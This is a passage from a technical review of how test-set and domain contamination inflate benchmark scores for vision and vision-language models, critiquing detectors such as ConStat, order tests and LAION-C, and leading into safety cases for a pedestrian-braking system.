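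False alarms are harder to assess. Dekoninck and colleagues simulated clean models 1,000 times in each of several scenarios, and ConStat gave reliable p-values. But they built the simulated model to be equally good at both benchmarks, and real models may not be. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8k than its score on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, would predict. The researchers suspect the answer format, since GSM8k lets a model write out its reasoning while MathQA requires an immediate choice between options. If they are right, the gap is real but is not evidence of leaked questions. ConStat also measures inflation only relative to the reference models, so it misses any inflation that they all share.

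ConStat's formula is almost the same as the one for effective robustness, since both subtract the score predicted from other models from a model's actual score. Suppose that D is ImageNet-Sketch, the reference benchmark is ImageNet's ordinary photographs, and the reference models all trained on ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on LAION scores about 36 points above the trend on sketches. Those points count as robustness under Taori and colleagues' measure, but would count as contamination under ConStat. The calculation can't show which is right because it doesn't use any information about CLIP's training data.

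If the reference benchmark consists of new sketches instead, training on other sketches should help about equally on both tests, and δ will be close to zero. ImageNet-R would have much the same problem, since it also consists of renditions. ConStat can therefore reveal sample contamination. It responds to domain contamination only when the reference benchmark lies outside the domain, and then it can't distinguish contamination from real generalisation.

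### Changing the picture so that the answer changes

Rewording a question is a weak check on a vision-language model, because the model may still recognise the picture. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, change the picture instead. For each multiple-choice question, they pick a wrong option at random to become the correct answer. A language model describes how the picture must change to fit the new answer, and an image generator redraws it from that description while following the outlines of the original. In one example, a speed limit sign changes from 35 to 45 and the rest of the scene stays much the same. People then discard pictures that leave the question without a clear answer. This step removed 325 of the 765 questions in RealWorldQA, a benchmark about everyday scenes, and about two-thirds of the 1,500 in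 MMStar, a broader benchmark.

A model that has memorised a picture and its answer should tend to repeat that answer when the picture is altered. Park and colleagues therefore flag a model as contaminated if it scores lower on the altered questions than on the originals. They tested this method by fine-tuning two open models on the benchmarks.

| Model | Original MMStar questions | Altered questions | Change |
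|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 points |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, three passes through the test | 50.7% | 37.0% | −13.7 points |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 points |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, three passes through the test | 99.0% | 56.0% | −43.0 points |

All 12 contaminated models in the MMStar experiment lost accuracy, and both clean models gained. The direction of the change therefore separated the two groups without error, but two clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

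The large gains show that the altered questions are much easier, partly because the generator often draws the relevant object larger and more clearly. A contaminated LLaVA model could lose 30 points relative to the clean one and still not be flagged. The rule would also have wrongly flagged clean models under an earlier version of the instructions for describing the new picture, because those models did much worse on the altered questions than on the originals. Park and colleagues needed clean models to establish that the altered questions were not harder, although they present their method as having the advantage of needing no clean model for comparison. Fitting a difficulty curve, as ConStat does, would deal with both errors.

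The signal was weakest in the most realistic experiment, in which Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into a set of 665,000 training examples and trained LLaVA on it once. The model scored 51.8% on the original questions and 50.0% on the altered ones, a difference of eight questions out of 440. The clean model's score rose from 52.1% to 56.4%. The leak had not raised the score on the original questions, so there was little inflation to detect. Leaks in web data are probably more like this single pass than like three passes through the test.

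The method tests for memorised items, and Park and colleagues define the degree of contamination as the number of times a model trained on an exact copy. Altering a photograph of a road does not change its domain. If someone redrew a test sketch of a dog as a sketch of a cat, a model trained on millions of web sketches could recognise both, and the check would not detect that the model had trained on the domain. The check could provide evidence of domain contamination only if the alteration changed the style to one absent from the training data, which is the idea behind test sets such as LAION-C.

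### Testing for the published order of test items

Benchmarks are usually distributed as files with a fixed order. A model that trained on such a file may find the published order more probable than a shuffled one, whereas a model that never trained on it should have no preference. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, applied this idea, which comes from earlier work on language models, to questions about medical images. They add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the correct answers in the published order, do the same for 10,000 random orders, and compute

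p = (1 + number of random orders that score at least as high) / 10,001

A small p means that the published order scores unusually well.

On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, all five medical and general models tested had p-values of 0.0028 or lower. BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical questions, had a p-value of 1. The public copy is labelled as training data, so developers may well have used it. On three benchmarks meant for testing, two of the 12 model-benchmark pairs had p-values below 0.01: Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE-En (0.0005) and LLaVA-OneVision on PathVQA (0.002).

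The PathVQA result was a false alarm. BLIP-2 had a p-value of 0.0016 on the same benchmark, although it is very unlikely to have trained on it. Xu and colleagues attribute both results to the file, which seems to group questions by slide. The SLAKE-En result held up, since neither BLIP-2 nor a second general model, InstructBLIP, showed any preference there.

These controls are weaker than they look. On PathVQA, InstructBLIP had a p-value of 1, so a quirk of the file can produce a preference in one clean model and not another. The OmniMedVQA result has only one clean model without a preference to support it, which doesn't rule out a quirk. Xu and colleagues also repeated the test with the items sorted in an arbitrary order, and the signals disappeared. As they acknowledge, this would happen whether the model had memorised the order or the file grouped similar questions.

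The test as Xu and colleagues describe it has a more basic problem. A model can assign a higher probability to one order only if each item's probability depends on the items it read before. Xu and colleagues say that they can try new random orders using saved scores for each item, without running the model again. If an item's score stays the same wherever it appears, the test can only detect a link between position and score, such as easy questions coming early in the file. On that description, the SLAKE-En and OmniMedVQA results are much weaker evidence of training exposure than one would infer from their p-values.

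Even a sound order test would not detect domain contamination, because a model can't learn the order of the files in ImageNet-Sketch from other sketches. It would also miss copies scattered across the web, which don't appear in the benchmark's order. The test can't be applied to CLIP in this form, because CLIP matches individual images with texts and does not assign probabilities to a sequence.

In the same audit, an embedding search matched 20 SLAKE-En images to very similar figures in a large medical collection. Only an image search could find these matches. Xu and colleagues inspected the pairs and found that at least 19 showed the same type of scan from the same angle but a different patient. For these images, any model trained on that collection has domain contamination with almost no sample contamination.

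### Likelihood scores and differences between domains

Other detectors examine one item at a time. They rely on the assumption that a model gives higher probabilities to text it has trained on, so an item with an unusually high probability was probably in the training data. Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination in language models, sorted the papers' underlying assumptions into eight groups, and tested three of the groups.

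Fu and colleagues used models with known training data, and compared up to 1,000 items from each training set with held-out items of the same kind. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranked a random training item above a random held-out one, so 50% is no better than guessing. For data from pretraining, the first stage of training on general text, the average across detectors was between 49% and 53% in the domains they highlight. Some detectors did far better on fine-tuning data, and one reached 99.4% on a set of medical texts. They suspect that models mostly learn the general patterns of their pretraining data rather than memorise individual items.

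The detectors gave very different results when the training and held-out items came from different domains. One detector uses perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. For the language model Pythia-6.9B, the average perplexity was 13.2 for YouTube subtitles in the training data and 12.7 for held-out subtitles. For scientific papers, the figures were 7.9 and 8.0. Perplexity depended far more on the domain than on whether the model had trained on the item. A perplexity detector would therefore look accurate at separating training papers from held-out subtitles, but would tend to get the answer backwards with training subtitles and held-out papers. Fu and colleagues found this pattern across many pairs of domains.

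This sensitivity cannot by itself establish domain contamination. Pythia's training data included both papers and subtitles, and papers got lower perplexity because they are more predictable to the model, which is not evidence that it trained on more of them. Separating predictability from exposure would require a comparable model that had never trained on the domain, and no such model is available. CLIP's similarity scores have the same weakness, since a clear drawing of a common animal may match its caption well whether or not CLIP trained on drawings.

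Xu and colleagues scored each SLAKE-En answer by its least expected words and looked for answers that were much more predictable for one model than for the others. For two models, about 24% of the answers stood out, and the 25 most predictable answers were the same for both. In an earlier draft, they took this as evidence of shared training data. They then added BLIP-2 to the comparison. About 20% of the answers stood out for it too, and it had the same 25 most predictable answers. The most predictable answers were mostly short ones such as "yes" and "no". Xu and colleagues withdrew their interpretation and now advise against this kind of comparison without a model from outside the field.

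### Correcting answers while the model runs

In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) try to remove the effect of contamination without changing the test or the model's weights. They train a small network that slightly alters the numerical representation of each question before the model processes it. The training pushes the contaminated model's answers towards those of a less contaminated reference model, typically the same model before fine-tuning.

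The paper uses "domain-level contamination" more narrowly than is usual for images. It means that the training data come from roughly the same distribution as the benchmark, as when a developer randomly splits a benchmark, trains on one half and tests on the other. By this definition, training on half of ImageNet-Sketch contaminates the other half, but training on other sketches from the web may not count as contamination.

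Even in this narrow sense, the effect varies widely between benchmarks. Chai and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on general data mixed with leaked benchmark items, each repeated three times. In the domain-level condition, the model scored 86% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 27% for a model trained without the leaked items. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, the scores were 48% and 41%. TruthfulQA's questions may have more in common with one another than MMLU's, so training on some would help more with the rest.

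This kind of correction suits a model that was contaminated late and still has an earlier, cleaner version. CLIP's training data contained drawings from the start, so no earlier version can show how CLIP would behave without them.

### Sorting tests by distance from the training data

Researchers can also leave the scores as they are and examine how accuracy changes as tests become less familiar to the model. They can measure familiarity with a nearest-neighbour search if the training data is open, but they need a substitute if it is secret.

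*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets, each scored for its distance from ImageNet. Half of the score comes from a network that estimates how unusual the dataset's images look compared with ImageNet's. The other half comes from how much probability CLIP gives to the dataset's class names when they are mixed with ImageNet's. The more distant a dataset was, the less CLIP gained from fine-tuning (r = −0.76), and on the most distant datasets fine-tuning made it less accurate.

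This is consistent with domain contamination, as the researchers say, but it would also be expected if fine-tuning on ImageNet made CLIP forget other things. ImageNet is also the wrong dataset to measure distance from for this purpose, because a test can be far from ImageNet and still be very familiar to CLIP. Clipart, for example, is unlike anything in ImageNet but common on the web. The correlation also comes mostly from the class names. The image half of the score alone has a correlation of only −0.10, compared with −0.61 for the text half, so the ranking provides little information about visual style, which is what matters for the shift from photographs to drawings.

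Teterwak, Saito and colleagues split the test items themselves in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024). According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, they separate samples by whether the model learned them during pretraining, and study how well it generalises from samples it learned to ones it saw but did not learn. This addresses a gap in the distance approach, because a model does not learn every picture it trains on. CLIP, for example, makes mistakes on duplicated sketches.

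But learning something is different from being exposed to it. If researchers judge learning from the model's outputs, the "unlearned" group will include difficult images of every kind, even ordinary photographs that are blurred or badly labelled. Accuracy on that group would then be low partly because of how the images were selected, as it is in ImageNet-A. Splitting images by whether the model learned them can show where it is weak, but not how it would perform if a domain had been missing from its training data.

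### Effective robustness with several baselines

Effective robustness can also be adjusted for differences in training data. The usual baseline suits models trained on ImageNet but not models trained on web data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) proposes controlling for accuracy on several in-distribution test sets that together cover the training data of all the models being compared.

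With two ordinary test sets, the measure becomes

ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_photo(f), acc_web(f))

where acc_photo is accuracy on ImageNet photographs, acc_web is accuracy on held-out images from the web, and β is the shifted accuracy expected from a model with those two scores. In the earlier invented example, a model got 62% of sketches right, 12 points more than the ImageNet baseline predicted. Now suppose that models with the same accuracy on both photographs and held-out web images typically get 61% of sketches right. The effective robustness falls to one point, because most of the apparent advantage is what one would expect from a model that is good at web images, including the drawings among them.

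This requires no retraining and compares models more fairly than the original measure. It needs a second test set that has reliable class labels and resembles the training data, but the resemblance is hard to confirm if the developer keeps the training data secret. It also needs enough baseline models to fit β. The result is still a comparison with other models. It can show that a web-trained model handles sketches about as well as expected from its accuracy on web images, but not how many sketches the model would get right if it had never trained on any.

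### Making a model unlearn a domain

Unlearning tries to remove what a finished model has learned about a domain by training it further. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* applied this to CLIP, with DomainNet as the data to unlearn. To preserve CLIP's general abilities, the paper continued ordinary CLIP training on 595,000 captioned web images. At the same time, to remove DomainNet, it attached a small classifier for distinguishing DomainNet images from random noise, and trained CLIP's image network to make the two indistinguishable.

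The fair comparison is with a control model that had the same extra training on captioned images but no unlearning. The last column is the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the control's.

| Test set | Control | Unlearned | Ratio (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 52.0% | 48.8% | 0.94 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 31.5% | 30.7% | 0.97 |
| ImageNet-R | 56.8% | 52.7% | 0.93 |
| DomainNet-Real | 80.7% | 73.3% | 0.91 |
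| DomainNet-Painting | 53.9% | 47.0% | 0.87 |
| DomainNet-Infograph | 41.0% | 34.0% | 0.83 |
| DomainNet-Sketch | 57.2% | 45.5% | 0.80 |
| DomainNet-Clipart | 67.0% | 53.0% | 0.79 |
| DomainNet-Quickdraw | 8.2% | 0.3% | 0.04 |

The unlearned model behaves differently from one that never trained on renditions. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on photographs alone, the ratio was around 0.4 for most rendition tests and around 1 or higher for natural ones. Unlearning lowered accuracy on DomainNet's sketches by only a fifth and barely affected ImageNet-Sketch, where the relative loss was smaller than on ordinary photographs. It also lowered accuracy on DomainNet's photographs by seven points, a loss that training without renditions would not have caused. Unlearning seems to have removed part of what CLIP learned about DomainNet as a collection but left what it learned about sketches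 in general.

Unlearning can also make the estimate too low. On quick drawings, the unlearned model's accuracy is 0.3%, no better than guessing among 345 classes. A model trained only on photographs would still transfer some of what it learned to drawings, but training a network to treat drawings as noise can destroy that ability too. A score after unlearning may therefore be higher or lower than the clean score, and there is no obvious way to tell which.

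The researchers call unlearning an approximation, and they used it to compare ways of fine-tuning CLIP, not to estimate a corrected score. They judged its success by the drop on DomainNet. A better check would be to take the CLIP model that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained on 57 million random images, make it unlearn renditions, and compare it with their photograph-only model of the same size. If the two models got similar scores and made similar mistakes, unlearning would be much more credible for models that cannot be retrained.

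The researchers also proposed a fine-tuning method, CLIP-DCA. It adds a second output to CLIP's image network that learns to describe an image's style, and trains the classification output to be statistically independent of it. For this, they generated 4,096 images in 512 styles, such as pixel art. Starting from the unlearned model, CLIP-DCA averaged 52.1% on the 33 datasets, compared with 49.0% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same photographs and captions. On ImageNet-R it reached 62.2%, more than the original CLIP's 59.7% before unlearning.

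These scores are not evidence of how CLIP-DCA performs on an unseen domain, though it may well be a useful way to fine-tune a model. Some of CLIP's knowledge of renditions survived the unlearning, and fine-tuning may have restored more of it. The generated images also include renditions, and training on them is a mild form of domain contamination for a test such as ImageNet-R, even though they have no class labels.

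To estimate a clean score roughly, it is probably better to multiply the model's score by the ratio found for a similar model that someone has retrained. OpenAI's CLIP gets 42.3% of ImageNet-Sketch right. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' average ratios for renditions, 0.45 to 0.54, would put its accuracy without training on renditions at about 19% to 23%. This assumes that OpenAI's secret data contain renditions in roughly the same amounts as LAION, and that the ratio holds for a training set seven times larger. Both assumptions are uncertain, but anyone with open data and enough computing power could test the second.

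## Building test images that web data do not contain

If a test's images were unlike anything in a web dataset, its scores would need no correction for contamination. ImageNet-C roughly met that condition for models trained on ImageNet, because the blur, noise and compression that its software adds are rare in ImageNet's training photographs, but they are common on the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures for all four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts). Recent models also do well on ImageNet-C, averaging close to or above 60% accuracy even at the strongest settings. This could be because they handle new distortions better or because they have already trained on these ones.

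To separate the two explanations, Li and colleagues built a replacement called LAION-C, which they presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025. Its distortions are so artificial that they should hardly ever occur online.

### Six artificial distortions

LAION-C starts from 4,368 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, 273 for each of 16 broad classes such as dog, boat, chair and tool. Li and colleagues applied each of six distortions at five strengths to every photograph, producing 131,040 images. Random guessing would classify 6.25% of them correctly.

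| Distortion | What the software does | Weakest to strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a patch of another photograph in a similar colour | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short line segments in the local average colour | 224 to 60 vertical sections |
| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and displaces the colour channels | 4 to 20 regions |
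| Luminance Checkerboard | Changes the brightness of a 14 × 14 grid in a checkerboard pattern | Changes of 50 to as much as 255 brightness levels |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes small patches of other photographs at random positions | 100 to 1,200 patches |

To make a Mosaic image from a photograph of a dog, the software cuts the picture into square tiles and computes the average colour of each. It then replaces every tile with the patch from another ImageNet photograph whose average colour is closest. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so the weakest setting has 56 tiles per side and leaves the dog's outline fairly clear. The strongest has only eight per side, and the dog becomes 64 unrelated scraps whose colours roughly follow the original. (The paper also describes the settings as the number of tiles per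 side, but that can't be right, since accuracy falls as the number rises.)

Stickers hides the object under 16×16-pixel patches. Li and colleagues estimate that the patches cover about 66% of the object at the weakest setting and 92% at the strongest. Each patch also adds misleading detail, such as a bit of fur or part of a wheel, so a model has to identify the object from the fragments still visible and ignore the patches.

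### Whether the distortions are new to the models

Li and colleagues made the LAION-C images in 2023 and 2024, after LAION's release, so a model trained only on LAION cannot have memorised them. It could still have trained on similar images. The researchers give three arguments that LAION-C is further out of distribution than ImageNet-C.

The search of LAION covered only ImageNet-C's corruptions, and Li and colleagues report no such search for their own six distortions. Photo mosaics and glitch art are established genres, and the Glitched distortion is based on a public program for making glitch art, so LAION probably contains some pictures like these. The other four distortions are more likely to be absent. Searching for all six would take little effort.

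Models also do much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, but this does not by itself show that LAION-C's images are unfamiliar, because familiar kinds of images can also be hard. No model can classify a photograph taken in complete darkness, however many dark photographs it has trained on. In a less extreme case, *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) reports that the accuracy of open vision-language models declined gradually under moderate blur and broke down under heavy blur. Blur is common in web data, but heavy blur destroys information that training cannot restore.

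Unfamiliar images can also be easy. One of the models gets 98.6% of the Luminance Checkerboard images right, so that distortion would count as familiar if high accuracy implied familiarity.

Low accuracy was also partly a design choice. Li and colleagues tried a larger pool of distortions, chose ones that were challenging enough, and set their strengths so that either people or a standard network (ViT-B) would do no better than chance at the top level. The lower scores therefore mostly confirm that the test is hard, as intended.

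The third argument uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure that researchers developed to compare computer-generated images with real ones. A network turns every image in two collections into a vector of features. The FID then compares the mean and spread of those vectors:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two mean vectors, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical collections have an FID of zero. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If one collection has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the FID is 4 + 1 = 5.

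Li and colleagues found an FID of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. They computed the features with a CLIP-trained network. CLIP learned its features by matching images to captions, so they largely represent what a caption would mention. If a distortion stops CLIP from recognising a dog, the picture's features will move away from those of other dog pictures, even if CLIP has trained on that distortion. The FID then partly measures how hard the images are to recognise. Repeating the calculation with a network trained without captions, such as DINO, would be a useful check.

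The FID also compares whole collections, so it cannot show that one of them lacks a certain kind of image. If one in 1,000 images in LAION-400M were a photo mosaic, those 400,000 pictures would barely affect LAION's mean, and a test set of mosaics would still be far from that mean. ImageNet-Sketch is probably far from LAION by this measure too, although LAION contains millions of drawings. A nearest-neighbour search, like the one Mayilvahanan and colleagues used on the ImageNet test sets in 2023, would test more directly whether LAION contains similar images.

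Li and colleagues also give no FID for the undistorted photographs, so readers can't tell how much of the 70 comes from the distortions and how much from having only 16 kinds of object. Their conclusion that LAION-C is more out of distribution than ImageNet-C is probably right, but mainly because of how they made the images.

### Scores of models and people

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and ran GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of 48,000 images. For comparison, 19 students classified distorted images in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student did 600 trials, for a total of 11,400. The warm-up used other distortions so that the students could not practise on the ones in the test.

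| Distortion | Best human | Average human | EVA-G | EVA02-L | ViT-L, from OpenAI's CLIP | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50, ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0% | 50.8% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 28.0% |
| Vertical Lines | 55.3% | 43.6% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 49.8% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 18.8% |
| Glitched | 78.7% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 68.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 20.8% |
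| Luminance Checkerboard | 63.4% | 53.1% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 98.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 23.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 40.4% | 34.3% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 55.4% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 35.7% | 29.1% | 53.4% | 40.6% | 22.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 7.0% |
| Average | 55.2% | 47.0% | 67.5% | 66.8% | 57.8% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 19.9% |

The best model's average is 12 points above the best human's. Nearly all of this lead comes from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers distortions, where the top model beats the top person by 18 to 41 points. On the other three, the two are within five points of each other, and at the strongest setting of Vertical Lines, people did better than every model.

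The 55.2% for the best human is the average of the best score on each distortion. Each student seems to have seen only two distortions, so no single person achieved that average. Taking the best of roughly six people on each distortion makes the human standard harder to beat. The time limit and the vision models' training on labelled ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object both favour the models. The results support the claim that the best models match people at this task under these conditions.

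The models may not be recognising the same things that people do. Li and colleagues suspect that they use whatever background remains visible, for example by inferring a boat from patches of water. They also measured error consistency, which is how often two observers are both right or both wrong, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Suppose a person gets 50% of images right and a model 70%. By chance they would both be right on 35% and both wrong on 15%, so p_e is 0.5. If they agree on 65% of images, κ is 0.15/0.5, or 0.3. Values for models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.45, where 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same images.

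The two best models, both EVA models, were also trained with masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why models do so well on partly covered objects. If so, this training method, rather than web pictures, partly prepared the EVA models for Stickers and Geometric Shapes. The explanation is incomplete, though, because the larger BEiT-v2 model was also trained this way and gets only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

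### Good generalisation and the "illusion"

Li and colleagues call their results reassuring because they suggest that the best models have become better at handling unexpected input, not just the distortions in their training data. This seems to contradict Mayilvahanan and colleagues' claim that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of OOD generalisation. Roland Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel worked on both papers.

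Both findings can be true because the experiments measure different things. The retraining experiment identifies the source of much of CLIP's score on drawings. LAION-C measures how well finished models recognise distorted photographs, whatever the source of that ability. A model can therefore have an inflated score on sketches and still recognise photographs distorted with stickers.

A model can also match people and still lose much of its accuracy on distorted images. A large CLIP-based model (ViT-H) classifies 99.8% of undistorted photographs into the right one of the 16 classes, but only 57.3% of LAION-C images. It matches the best human because people find these images very hard too.

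LAION-C's results also give little evidence that web-scale data help. Li and colleagues list two ViT-B models with almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The one pretrained on two billion LAION images gets 36.4% on LAION-C, while the one pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, gets 47.1%. However, the LAION model also divides pictures into coarser patches, which may matter for distortions this fine. Larger web-trained models do much better, but to credit web data with the improvement, one would have to train the same network on both kinds of data.

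### What training on the distortions does to the scores

Li and colleagues also checked whether the distorted images still contain enough information to be classified. They fine-tuned the ViT-H model on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the LAION-C distortions applied, then tested it again.

| Distortion | Average before | Average after | Strongest setting before | Strongest setting after |
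|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 47.1% | 93.4% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 56.6% | 92.5% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 6.3% | 73.7% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 8.1% | 14.3% |

These results help to separate images that are unfamiliar to the model from images that are impossible to classify. At the strongest setting of Vertical Lines, fine-tuning raises accuracy from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the images contained the necessary information but the model had not learned to use it. At the strongest setting of Stickers, accuracy reaches only 14.3% even after fine-tuning, so most of the useful information is probably gone. The gain from fine-tuning is better evidence of unfamiliarity than low accuracy is. Li and colleagues would have made a stronger argument by comparing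 this gain with the gain from fine-tuning on ImageNet-C.

The figures for two distortions, Stickers and Geometric Shapes, need caution. Li and colleagues list accuracy at all five strengths. For Stickers, these values average 45.4% before fine-tuning and 61.0% after, instead of 24.6% and 67.4%, so the gain is either 16 points or 43. For Geometric Shapes, the values before fine-tuning average 12.3% instead of 64.4%. The two sets of figures agree much more closely for the other four distortions.

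Fine-tuning raises the average score over the six distortions from 57% to 88%, far above the score of any model or person in the main comparison. A developer could therefore reach the top of the ranking by adding these distortions to a model's training set, even if the model did not improve on any other new distortion. Ordinary tests would not reveal the added training, since accuracy on undistorted photographs barely changed (99.8% before fine-tuning and 99.2% after).

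Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but they have published both the images and the code, so anyone can make more such images. They cite earlier work that found a similar problem with ImageNet-C, where some training methods raised scores only because their altered training images resembled the benchmark's corruptions.

### Unfamiliarity relative to a model

Most developers of vision-language models do not disclose their training data, so it is hard to design images that the data do not contain. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead defines unfamiliarity relative to the model. It counts an object as out of distribution if the object is marginal to the scene or has an unusual form, because the model probably had little practice in training at linking such views to the object's name. A bicycle half hidden behind a bus would be an example.

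Their source is labelled photographs from four public datasets, two of which consist of street scenes recorded from cars. They select objects as follows:

1. CLIP and BLIP-2 score how well each photograph matches each category name.
2. Each model flags an object that is present if its score is below 0.05 or if another category scores higher.
3. Objects flagged by one model form the simple set, and objects flagged by both form the hard set.
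4. People inspect a sample of the results.

Lin and colleagues justify the scores by showing that a perfectly trained contrastive model would give

f(x, c) = τ PMI(x, c) + b(x)

where x is the image, c is the category name, τ is a constant and b(x) depends only on the image. A low score would then mean that the name and the image are only weakly associated. This supports ranking names for the same image, but a fixed threshold also compares different images, which requires a further step to remove b(x).

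In the benchmark, models answer whether an image contains a given object, and also answer the question in negative form, so guessing gets 50%. Ten models scored between 85% and 93% on ordinary objects and between 58% and 69% on the hard set. GPT-4o fell from 92.0% to 65.1%.

These are large drops, but Lin and colleagues selected the objects for being difficult, much as the makers of ImageNet-A did. In a photograph with several objects, only one category can have the highest score, so the rule as written flags all the others, however familiar. Lin and colleagues say that blurred or partly hidden objects are hard but still in-distribution, yet selecting for low scores will pick up many of those too. The selection depends little on the particular scoring models, though. When Lin and colleagues used other pairs, the accuracy of four tested models changed by at most 2.2 points.

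Lin and colleagues also looked for overlap with the training data of 50 open models. They applied the same selection to training photographs from COCO, one of their four sources, and searched the accompanying text in each model's training data for the flagged object. For 49 models, they could say with 95% confidence that the text named the object in at most 5% of cases. With a 2% limit, this held for only 27 models.

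This shows that the training text rarely names the flagged object in that particular picture, but the model may still have trained on similar objects and scenes. Lin and colleagues chose only models that had trained on COCO, and a model whose training text never mentioned the bicycle behind the bus may have trained on thousands of other bicycles. The check therefore provides almost no evidence about domain contamination.

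For GPT-4o and Gemini, whose training data are secret, the evidence that OODBench's images are out of distribution is that accuracy drops about as much as it does for two open models. Any sufficiently hard set of images could cause such a drop. OODBench is useful for finding objects that models overlook in ordinary scenes, but it can't show that those scenes are outside the training distribution.

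### How public tests age

No one appears to have published LAION-C scores for the leading models of 2026. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most recent general-purpose models that Li and colleagues tested, are several generations old. Newer studies test related abilities. In *DistortBench*, Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026) asked 18 vision-language models to identify the type and severity of a distortion. The best model got 61.9% right, compared with 65.7% for a majority vote among people. But identifying a distortion is a different task from recognising the object in the distorted image. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) includes models as recent as GPT-5.5, but it studies Gestalt grouping, which is how observers combine separate elements into a whole.

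Newer models' scores on LAION-C would be harder to interpret than those from 2025, because developers may have trained on the published distortions. Accidental copying is a smaller concern. Even if a web scrape picked up all 131,040 images, they would make up less than one in 15,000 images in a dataset of two billion. A few copies would probably matter little, since Kempf and colleagues had to add many images of the tested kind before accuracy rose much. Deliberately adding the distortions to a training set could have an effect closer to that of fine-tuning.

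Taking new photographs keeps copies of the test images out of web data for a while, but it does not prevent domain contamination. For example, ObjectNet's photographs have no near-duplicates in LAION-400M, yet most are more similar to some image in it than to any image in ImageNet. A new photograph of a foggy street will likewise resemble many already online.

A private test set stays useful longer than a public one because developers can't train on images they don't have. But testing a closed model usually means sending the images to its developer, who could keep them. Distortions produced by software can avoid this problem because an evaluator can write a new one for each round of testing and publish it only afterwards. The evaluator would still have to show that each new distortion is about as hard as the last, since a change in score could otherwise reflect a change in the test's difficulty.

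## Which safety claims each kind of contamination undermines

A contaminated score can overstate one ability and still be fair evidence of another, so its value depends on what the developer wants to conclude from it. Developers of systems that could injure people set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment.

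### A published safety case for a pedestrian detector

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For example, the claim might be that a car's camera software detects pedestrians reliably in clear daylight, and the evidence might be its detection rate on a set of test images. The argument might be that this rate supports the claim because the images are typical of the roads where the car will drive and the software never trained on them. If the training data contain copies of the test images, this argument fails even if the developer calculated the detection rate correctly.

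*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a machine-learning component, published because researchers had few open examples to study. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When its radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then checks whether the image is too unlike the training data to trust, and simple rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes.

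The team followed AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. It combines reusable argument patterns with a six-stage process for producing the evidence.

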